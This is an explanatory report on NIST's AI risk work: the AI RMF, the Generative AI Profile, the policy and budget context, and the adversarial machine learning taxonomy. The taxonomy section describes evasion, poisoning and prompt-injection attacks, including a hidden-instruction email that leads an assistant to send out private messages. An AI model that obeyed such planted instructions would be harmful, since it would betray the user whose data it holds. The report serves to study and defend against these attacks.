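# NIST and the US federal effort to measure and manage AI risk

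## What NIST is and how it came to work on AI risk

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement and standards agency, within the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. Its scientists keep official time, calibrate instruments and sell reference materials, which are samples of known composition that other laboratories use to check their equipment. They also write technical guidance, much of it about computers. Specialists call such a body a national measurement institute, and NIST has lately been keen to use the label. Boehm (2025) told the agency's outside advisers in *NIST's Response to VCAT 2024 Annual Report Recommendations* that its homepage now has a section headed "America's national measurement institute".

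NIST publishes voluntary guidance for industry, which nobody has to follow unless a law, a contract or a regulator refers to it. It is not a regulator and does not license products, inspect companies or fine anyone. Its work on AI follows the same pattern. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Later that year it began hosting a small center that tests the most capable models.

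### How voluntary guidance acquires force

The guidance can still have an effect, as the history of an earlier document, the Cybersecurity Framework, makes fairly clear. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to work with industry on a common approach to protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, from cyberattack. NIST published the framework a year later, and private companies could choose whether to use it. It grouped security work under five headings (identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and listed existing technical standards under each. NIST added a sixth heading, govern, in 2024.

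Other institutions then began to build on the framework. In 2016 staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases against companies with careless data security, wrote that the framework was consistent with how the commission already judged such cases. In 2017 President Trump required every federal agency to use the framework to manage its own cyber risk. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defense in certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security program reasonably conforms to the framework or to one of several other recognized standards. Large buyers put the framework into their contracts with suppliers. The Defense Department's contracts require suppliers that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow a separate NIST publication on such information.

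NIST gained no new power from any of this. The president used his authority over agencies, Ohio used its authority over its own courts, and the buyers used their purchasing power. The same document is therefore compulsory for a federal department, a legal defense for a company in Ohio, and optional guidance for most other people. It can also lose its force without any change by NIST, because whoever wrote a reference to it can repeal that reference. Its wide adoption is good evidence that lawmakers and buyers found it convenient to cite, but weak evidence, if any, that companies that follow it suffer fewer breaches.

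### Measuring a risk and managing it

Most of NIST's AI guidance comes from its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of the agency's five laboratories. The others cover communications technology, engineering, materials, and physical measurement. ITL works on measurements, testing, and standards for information technology, according to CyberScoop. It sets the encryption standards that federal agencies use and runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws.

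Measuring AI risk and managing it are different jobs, though discussions of "AI risk" tend to run them together. Suppose a tester puts a thousand dangerous questions to a chatbot and counts thirty usable answers. The resulting figure, 3 percent, is a measurement, and another tester who repeats the procedure should get something close to it. Deciding whether to release the chatbot, restrict it or train it further is management. Two sensible organizations could agree on the figure and make opposite decisions, because the decision also depends on how much harm a usable answer could do, who is likely to ask, what good the product does otherwise, and how much risk the developer is prepared to accept (its risk tolerance).

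An AI test score is less stable than a measurement of length or voltage because it changes with the choice of questions, the version of the model and how hard the tester tries. NIST has more than a century of experience in standardizing measurements, but AI has few agreed units, and Congress's best-known AI request to the agency was for a document on managing risk.

### The mandates, 2020 to 2026

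That request came in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense bill. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, the act created a new chapter of the US Code and a separate section, 278h–1, which deals with NIST. Congress gave the agency two years to develop, with public and private partners, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and told it to update the framework periodically. NIST produced the AI RMF in response, and could not have made it binding because Congress had specified that it be voluntary. Congress also told NIST to support research on measuring AI systems, help write technical standards, and offer common definitions for words such as "safety", "robustness" and "bias".

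The act also matters because only Congress can cancel the duty to maintain a risk framework, whereas every later step in this history is a presidential instruction that the next president can cancel.

President Biden gave NIST a much longer list of tasks on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). NIST had 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), a companion to its guidance on secure software, and guidelines for red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of red-team tests to the government, and it tied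 those tests to NIST's forthcoming guidance. Had that arrangement lasted, a voluntary guideline would have become part of a legal duty, much as happened with the Cybersecurity Framework.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The replacement gave White House advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025). It also told them to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and have agencies suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. This ended the work Biden had assigned to NIST, but it did not oblige the agency to withdraw what it had already published, and it could not change the AI RMF's basis in the 2020 act. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the episode as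 the elimination of "overreaching and harmful AI policies", which is a strong description of NIST's work, since the agency had produced only guidance.

The action plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) counts nearly a hundred federal actions in the plan, and several of them fell to NIST. The agency was to revise the AI RMF, evaluate advanced American and Chinese models through its testing center, and publish guidelines to help other agencies test AI for themselves. It was also to bring together companies and researchers in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to speed up standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. Measuring AI's benefits was a change of emphasis, because Biden had asked NIST mostly about what could go wrong. But testing remained near the center of NIST's work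 under both presidents, and the agency's methods changed less than the rhetoric on either side would suggest.

Federal policy continued in that direction in 2026. In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls for hardening federal systems against AI-enabled risks and working with private companies on AI security. In August NIST (2026) announced that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, through its center for AI in manufacturing and its center for AI in critical infrastructure.

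The most recent order, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, a week after announcing the new term at the United Nations. He had complained about the word "artificial" as early as the launch of the action plan (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*).

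The order defines the new term by borrowing the 2020 act's definition of AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. An ordinary spam filter would seem to qualify. The term is easy to misread because "superintelligence" in the technology industry usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The order applies to websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that it leaves statutes as they are and does not require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ran out on 28 November, to propose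 a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing statutes.

So the order told NIST to change its terminology but not its duties. NIST complied quickly. The law firm Wiley Rein reported in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the agency had posted a notice saying it was updating its communications. By 30 September its main page on AI, first posted in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*, although the menu below still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". In early December Giella found that the State Department and the Department of Energy were also using both terms. By then, California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

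The change in terms may matter little to most agencies, but it could affect NIST a little more because its guidance gets its force from the people who cite it. Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and corporate compliance programs, where references to NIST's work are common. The existing documents are unlikely to be affected, but problems could arise with new editions, or if Congress adopted the proposed definition and changed what the 2020 act covers.

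### Money and staff

NIST's budget is also easy to misread because the headline totals include earmarks, which are funds that Congress routes through the agency to particular outside projects and buildings. The March *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing by the agency's budget and policy directors, provides the enacted figures up to fiscal 2026. The June *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) provides the fiscal 2027 figures. A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year. All sums are in millions of dollars.

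| Fiscal year and stage | Total | Total without earmarks | Laboratory programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 |
| 2025, enacted | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 |
| 2026, administration's request | 831.9 | 831.9 | 707.2 |
| 2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 1,183.9 | 843.9 |
| 2027, administration's request | 854.0 | 854.0 | 729.2 |
| 2027, House draft | 1,299.8 | 1,025.2 | 725.4 |

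Excluding earmarks, NIST's funding barely changed in 2025 and 2026. Its total funding fell in 2025 and rose sharply in 2026 mostly because of changes in earmarks. In 2026, funding for the laboratories, which do the scientific work, fell by about $13 million, while funding for building maintenance rose by about $40 million.

The administration's request for 2026 was far more drastic and would have cut NIST by $325 million. MeriTalk reported that the administration had complained about NIST funding curricula that "advance a radical climate agenda". A House subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed $1.28 billion for the agency. For 2027 the administration again asked for deep cuts, though it wanted $17 million more for AI, all of it for the model-testing center. McKenzie (2026) reported that House Republicans proposed far smaller cuts to science agencies than the White House had. That is true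 of NIST's total, but its laboratories would get slightly less under the House draft than under the administration's request. Apart from earmarks, the House draft would keep a $175 million program for smaller manufacturers that the administration wanted to stop funding.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. Neither chamber's figure is law, and a stopgap measure funds the government until 11 December 2026. The campaign group Stand Up for Science Foundation describes the final amounts as unsettled in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

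Congress has largely preserved NIST's laboratory funding, but the agency has lost much of its staff. Kevin Stine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), told an advisory board in early 2026 that the agency had shed more than 700 positions since Trump took office, CyberScoop reported. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) put the loss at 17 percent of NIST's staff, compared with about 10 percent for the federal civilian workforce. Laboratory funding fell by less than 2 percent between fiscal 2025 and 2026, too little to explain departures on that scale. Stine attributed them to personnel measures such as resignations and voluntary deferments. Across the science agencies that AIP examined, the heaviest losses were in administration and program management, which may have spared some of the technical work. ITL lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left. The remaining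 staff must meet new federal mandates on cybersecurity and post-quantum encryption as well as those on AI.

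## The AI Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile

The AI RMF applies to every kind of AI and to organizations of every size, so most of it concerns how people should organize their work rather than how they should build a model. NIST published it on 26 January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the drafting took 18 months, and more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies contributed. The timeline from NIST (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, two public drafts in 2022, and three workshops.

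### What NIST means by risk and trustworthiness

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. NIST gives no formula for combining the two, so one assessor could rate a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe as equal risks, while another could rate them very differently. The consequences can be good or bad, although most of the document deals with harm.

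NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It is valid and reliable, meaning it does its job and keeps doing it. It is safe, meaning it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It is secure and resilient against attacks and unexpected events. It is accountable and transparent, so people who deal with it can find out about the system and its outputs. It is explainable and interpretable, so an operator can learn how it reached an output and what the output means in context. It is privacy-enhanced. It is also fair, with its harmful biases under control, though NIST warns that reducing bias does not by itself make a system fair.

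These characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, and sometimes the more accurate model is harder to interpret. NIST acknowledges that analysis can identify such a conflict without resolving it. It leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgment, so the AI RMF sets no numerical limits on inaccuracy or bias.

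### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of the framework, divides risk management into four functions. Each function has categories, which together contain 72 subcategories.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, plans for trouble with suppliers |
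| Map | 5 | 18 | Describes the system's purpose, users, setting and limits, and its likely benefits and harms |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Chooses metrics, tests the system for the seven characteristics, tracks risks over time |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decides whether to proceed, treats the most serious risks first, monitors the system and switches it off if necessary |

Each subcategory describes an outcome. Map 1.5, for instance, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An organization satisfies it by setting and documenting any risk tolerance, however high or low.

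Govern applies across the other three functions. Most users would start a project with Map, which should give them enough information to make a first decision about whether to build or buy the system at all, and then continue to Measure or Manage. NIST does not require any order, and organizations may pick only the subcategories they want.

NIST also wrote a companion Playbook with suggested actions for each subcategory. Users may adopt as many or as few as they like, and NIST stresses that the Playbook is not a checklist. The agency planned to update it about twice a year, but the next update now has to wait for a revision of the framework. In March 2023 NIST also opened the Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center, a website that holds the framework, the Playbook and examples of how organizations have used them. Separate tables called crosswalks match the framework to international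 standards.

### An invented example: the clinic's booking assistant

Suppose a clinic buys a chatbot to book appointments. The chatbot also tells patients how to prepare for their visits, sometimes incorrectly.

Under Govern, the clinic puts one manager in charge of the chatbot, the clinic's leaders take responsibility for the decision to use it (Govern 2.3), and someone prepares a fallback in case the supplier's system fails (Govern 6.2).

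Under Map, the clinic writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong (Map 1.1 and 5.1). Giving a patient the wrong opening hours would waste her morning, but telling her that she may eat before an operation could endanger her. The clinic also sets its risk tolerance (Map 1.5), deciding to accept wrong advice in at most 1 percent of conversations. Its managers might have based that figure on how often their receptionists make mistakes. NIST recommends some human baseline of this sort but acknowledges that a fair comparison is difficult because machines do the same job differently.

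For the Measure function, staff draw 500 conversations at random from a trial with real patients, because test conditions should resemble actual use (Measure 2.3). A nurse who had no part in setting up the chatbot reviews them (Measure 1.3) and finds wrong advice in 10, a rate of 2 percent. To account for sampling error, the clinic also calculates a 95 percent interval, which runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 percent. The whole interval lies above the clinic's 1 percent tolerance, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the excess. The chatbot therefore fails Measure 2.6, which calls for evidence that the remaining risk is within the organization's tolerance. NIST's definition of risk also includes the severity of harm, so the clinic still has to check whether the ten errors concern serious matters such as surgery or minor ones such as parking.

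Under Manage, the clinic can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk (Manage 1.3). Suppose it mitigates the risk by sending every medical question to a receptionist, then tests the chatbot again. In a second sample of 500, the interval would fall entirely below 1 percent only if the nurse found no errors. In a sample of 2,000, the chatbot would still pass if she found 10 errors. Once the chatbot is in service, the clinic monitors it (Manage 4.1), keeps a way to switch it off (Manage 2.4) and tells affected patients about mistakes (Manage 4.3).

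The clinic could also have left the chatbot unchanged and raised its tolerance to 4 percent, since it had chosen the 1 percent figure itself. NIST asks only that a tolerance be reasonable and that organizations follow existing laws and sector guidelines, and nobody from the agency would check. Because the clinic wrote the figure down before the results came in, the exercise at least makes any later change visible.

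### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. NIST published the one for generative AI, which Biden's executive order had requested, on 26 July 2024. The profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
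2. confabulation, or false content in a confident tone (the popular word is "hallucination")
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. leaks and misuse of personal data
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias, and outputs that are all alike
7. poor arrangements between people and AI, such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement
8. damage to the integrity of information, including mass disinformation
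9. cyberattacks, both with AI and on it
10. infringement of intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. components from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted

NIST left out risks for which it saw no empirical evidence at the time, including speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Some of what it included is now dated. On the first risk, it cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did, but the models in that research are now more than two years old.

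Most of the document consists of tables of suggested actions. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of three major AI governance documents, counts more than 200 of them. Each action has a code that ties it to the framework. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the second action under Govern 1.3. Coverage is uneven, and many subcategories have no actions, because the public working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and incident disclosure.

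Confabulation shows how a reader gets from a risk to an action. NIST first explains that a language model confabulates because it predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and a likely sentence may be false. In its example, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. In the tables, the label "Confabulation" appears beside several actions. One of them, GV-5.1-002, is to give users documentation about the system before they interact with it, especially when the stakes are high. Another, GV-1.3-002, is to set minimum thresholds for performance and review them before approving a release. For the clinic, this would mean choosing the 1 percent in advance. NIST gives no figure here either, even though the profile covers a single technology and the action is specifically about thresholds.

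One of the two extensions NIST has begun is a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026 and announced it on the web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The note is only a plan for the profile, which is supposed to point operators to specific practices.

The other extension concerns what happens after something goes wrong, which the Core covers in only a few lines. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, and in November the agency published the findings as Internal Report (IR) 8621. According to NIST's announcement of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), "incident" covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, had proposed handling these separately, with updated cybersecurity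 guidance for attacks and new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Further work is to include how to collect evidence, how to share information about incidents, and who is responsible when a developer, a deployer and a user are all involved. IR 8621 mostly records participants' views, so the guidance itself is still to come.

### Who refers to the framework

As with the Cybersecurity Framework, any legal force the AI RMF has comes from other institutions. Dhiman reports that several federal agencies refer to it and that government buyers increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Two states went further and wrote NIST's documents into statutes.

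Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that used AI in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could demonstrate this care with a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF. Following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could also be a basis for an affirmative defense, a set of facts that a defendant can prove to escape liability.

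On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the act. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law has no duty of care, no compulsory risk management program and no affirmative defense (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). Companies instead get 60 days to fix a violation after notice from the attorney general (Byte Back, 2026). Losing the defense matters less than it might seem, because the duty of care is gone too. No court ever applied the defense, because Colorado postponed the original act and then repealed it before it took effect. The advocacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the state was giving up important safety and testing requirements.

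Texas still has a legal defense tied to the Generative AI Profile. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the profile or another recognized framework. A violation that the company cannot cure otherwise carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. Courts may struggle to decide what counts as substantial compliance, because each organization is free to choose which of the profile's suggested actions to take. And because the statute refers to the most recent version, any change that NIST makes to the profile will change the terms of the defense without a vote in Texas.

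### Does it work?

Legal references to the framework do not show how many organizations use it. Some websites give adoption rates for the Fortune 500 without naming a survey or a sample, so their figures are unreliable. Adoption would also be hard to count. Accredited auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, as Dhiman notes, but no certificate exists for the AI RMF, so a company that has used only a few suggestions from the Playbook can call itself an adopter.

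Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked for where adoption breaks down. They started from earlier work that, as they read it, suggests a gap between knowing the framework and using it. Instead of studying real organizations, they had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a consumer lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the system's operator. Each role dealt with two AI systems, a conventional model that scores loan applicants and a chatbot-like copilot that assists the staff who assess them. Each system presented three problems: a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and staff drifting into over-reliance on the system. Five runs of every combination produced 120 responses.

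A language model then scored the responses against a fixed rubric. It judged whether following the AI RMF had produced "governance value", roughly an improvement in the organization's ability to notice, decide on and correct problems, and whether this would plausibly reduce risk through a concrete mechanism. All 120 responses showed a full understanding of the role and turned the framework into sensible local tasks, but only 57 earned full credit for governance value, and only 22 of those also earned it for reducing risk. The top executive earned full credit for governance value in all 30 responses, the line executive in 18, the middle manager in 6 and the system's operator in 3. Risk reduction was more common in the scoring model cases (17 of 60) than in the copilot cases (5 of 60), and it never occurred in the copilot cases about over-reliance.

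The difference between the two systems is the more interesting result. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that a manager can adjust, whereas part of a copilot's danger is how tired or hurried staff come to rely on it. NIST wrote its guidance largely with testable systems in mind, so it could plausibly be weaker on this second kind of risk. The difference between roles is less surprising, because a response needed a strong connection to someone with the authority to act to earn full credit for governance value, and top executives already have that authority. Simons and Broniatowski interpret the gap as evidence about authority, not about who reasons better.

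Neither result says much about actual companies. The study covers one industry, the rubric has had no independent validation, and the statistical tests describe variation in the output of one language model. Simons and Broniatowski say as much and want to repeat the exercise with people. A further problem is that every response had the AI RMF to work from. With no comparison group, the 22 successes cannot show that the framework reduced risk even within the simulation. (The money came from an institute that NIST and the National Science Foundation support.)

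### The argument over thresholds

The obvious criticism of the AI RMF is that it contains no limits and has no record of results. A company can follow it faithfully and still release a harmful product if it has documented a high tolerance for risk. NIST comes closest to setting a limit in a passage of *Framing Risk* on unacceptable risks, for instance where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. NIST says the organization should then stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk, but the organization itself judges whether a risk is catastrophic.

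NIST has good reason not to set a single risk threshold for all AI. A 1 percent error rate might be excellent for a film recommender and intolerable for a system that doses insulin. The agency also points out that experts do not yet agree on how to measure many of these risks and that organizations can game a metric, so a fixed number might give false comfort. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, does assign systems to risk tiers, largely according to their intended purpose, but Dhiman cites scholars who argue that the tiers may misjudge the actual risk.

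This defense works against a universal threshold, but less well against thresholds for particular uses, which a profile could contain. It also does not excuse the lack of outcome data. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST promised that evaluations of the framework would be part of its future activities. The accompanying roadmap lists measuring effectiveness, case studies, and guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances among its top priorities, with the caveat that NIST's involvement depends on resources. More than three years later, NIST's website still presented all of this as future work. A flexible framework needs such evidence more than a rigid one does, because it leaves more choices to its users, who need to know which ones turn out well.

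### The ordered deletions and the unfinished revision

NIST is now revising the AI RMF in response to Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

How much text would be removed depends on whether the White House meant only the terms themselves or any discussion of the subjects. The *AI RMF Core* addresses DEI explicitly in Govern 3, which gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and in Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. The terms "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the Core. The closest match is Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models. The Generative AI Profile has far more on these subjects, including whole sections on information integrity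 and environmental effects, but the instruction mentions only the AI RMF.

The plan presented the change as a way to protect free speech and keep ideology out of AI. This argument has some merit. "Misinformation" is a contested label, a measurement agency has no special skill in judging political claims, and even voluntary guidance has influence when large buyers and states refer to it. A technical document might also last longer if neither party has a reason to rewrite it.

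Some of these passages, however, concern whether a system works. NIST notes in the profile that language models may perform worse in certain dialects and in languages other than English, which is a defect for anyone who relies on them, regardless of their views on DEI. NIST also gave a practical reason for wanting a diverse team, which was that people with different backgrounds notice different problems. Diversity in this sense includes discipline and expertise, so an editor could cut "demographics" from Govern 3.1 and keep most of the advice. Measure 2.11, on testing for fairness and bias, might also stay, since the instruction does not mention bias. The stronger objection may be procedural, because much of the framework's authority came from 18 months of open drafting, and deletions on White House instructions weaken NIST's claim that the text represents a consensus.

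In August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, the web page for NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still had a notice that a revised version was in progress. The text on NIST's site was still version 1.0, including the passages that the White House wants removed. Some websites already describe an "AI RMF 2.0", but they are unreliable, and NIST's own notice is the one to check.

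## The taxonomy of attacks and NIST's own tests of AI systems

The AI RMF calls for organizations to secure and test their AI systems, but it doesn't list the attacks they should expect or supply any tests. NIST scientists maintain a taxonomy of attacks on AI, and their colleagues run evaluations of AI applications, which could eventually give organizations better tools for the framework's Measure function.

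### A common vocabulary for attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defenses against them. NIST published its current taxonomy of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. By its count, researchers produced more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

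Some of those researchers come from machine learning and others from cybersecurity, and the two groups use terms differently. Suppose an attacker queries a company's model enough times to reconstruct how it works. A security engineer would normally call this a breach of confidentiality, while machine-learning researchers tend to class it as a privacy attack, even if no personal data leaks. Two companies that counted their "privacy incidents" could therefore be counting different things, in which case it would not make sense to add their totals.

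The taxonomy gives each attack a definition and an identifier, so that an incident report or a contract can refer to a single entry. Like the AI RMF, it sets no risk tolerance. NIST published it two months after Trump took office, with coauthors from its AI Safety Institute and the institute's British counterpart, so the change of administration did not stop this work.

### How the taxonomy sorts them

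Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions. One is the type of system, which may be predictive (it assigns labels or forecasts values) or generative. Another is the stage of the life cycle, chiefly whether the attack takes place during training or after deployment.

The attacker's goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), or to extract restricted information (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, another goal is misuse, which means getting help that the developer has tried to block. The attacker's capabilities are what she can control, such as part of the training data, the source code, or only the queries she sends. Her knowledge of the system ranges from complete (a "white-box" attack) to almost none ("black-box"). White-box attacks are less realistic, but defenders study them to learn how a system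 performs in the worst case.

These dimensions help to separate four common kinds of attack:

- **Evasion** alters an input so that a finished model misjudges it. Researchers have put stickers on road signs to fool the kind of vision system that a self-driving car might use.
- **Poisoning** corrupts the training data or the model itself, so the damage is already present when the system goes into service.
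- **Privacy attacks** recover information about the training data or the model. An attacker might work out, for instance, whether a hospital used a particular patient's record in training.
- **Prompt injection** uses text to make a generative model depart from its intended instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text herself. In the indirect form, she plants it in a document or web page that the model reads on someone else's behalf.

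Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images, rather than with mathematical optimization.

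An attack on an assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies illustrates the full classification. The attacker sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, which the assistant treats as the user's own.

| Dimension | The email attack |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative: the assistant writes text and acts on it |
| Stage of the life cycle | Deployment: the attacker does not touch the training |
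| Attacker's goal | Privacy compromise: she wants the assistant to send her private messages |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control over something the assistant will read, namely her own email |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box: she knows only what any outsider could know |

This is indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 in the index. The same method could serve a different goal. It would be an integrity violation if the instructions made the assistant summarize a contract falsely, and an availability attack if they made it stop working. The index lists indirect injection under all three goals but not under misuse, presumably because the person using the assistant is the victim.

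The classification also helps rule out ineffective defenses. Cleaning the training data would not stop this attack, but requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything would at least limit the damage.

### What defenses can and cannot do

Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the formal proofs that often show modern encryption to be secure under stated conditions. Developers therefore mostly adopt defenses because they seem to work, and many have soon failed. One team circumvented 13 published defenses against evasion, and another bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. The original tests of these defenses had often used weak attacks, but a competent attacker studies the defense and adapts to it.

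Three defenses against evasion have held up better. Developers can add manipulated examples with correct labels to the training data, although this takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. They can have the model judge many randomly altered copies of an input and take the most common answer, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes, though typically for only some inputs. They can also verify the model's behavior with formal methods, which require a lot of computing.

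The email assistant probably could not rely on a guarantee of this sort, because "small change" has a clear meaning for the pixels of an image but a much less clear one for a sentence, where an attacker can replace every word and keep the meaning.

The assistant is a simple AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. The 2025 edition has less than a page specifically on agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a new draft, Special Publication 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and the corresponding defenses and includes a separate index of those attacks. This focus seems overdue, because a successful injection does more harm when the system can send messages or run commands. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December 2026, so the entries may still change.

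### The proof of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that stop an AI system from answering forbidden requests. NIST said the result supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously instead of securing them once.

The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), by the NIST scientist who led the taxonomy. It assumes a policy that divides prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones, and an ideal system that has unlimited computing power and can take prompts of any length. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because adding harmless text to one produces another. The proof also assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of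 it.

The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
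3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, and output the prompt.
4. That program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down (20 bits if *n* is a million). For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
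5. So a short program would output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, and the checker therefore cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt.

A second theorem applies the same reasoning to real systems, which limit prompt length. Vassilev concludes from these results that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

This last step does not follow. The statement that the checker cannot verify concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length. A filter that blocks every message containing the word "bomb" will block infinitely many messages without proving anything about the programs that could print them. A filter that blocked all messages would be useless, but no adversarial prompt would get past it, so the conclusion cannot be true of every finite set of guardrails.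 Developers need to know whether guardrails can stop all harmful requests and still let useful ones through, and the theorem does not address that trade-off. The version for limited prompts has a further problem in one of its two cases, where the statement is false for every forbidden prompt and a checker should not verify it.

Even if the conclusion were right, it would establish only that a successful prompt exists, not how many there are or how long an attacker would need to find one. Vassilev stresses that the proof does not show attackers how to find such a prompt. The conclusion also could not show that updates make a system safe, since an updated set of guardrails is still finite.

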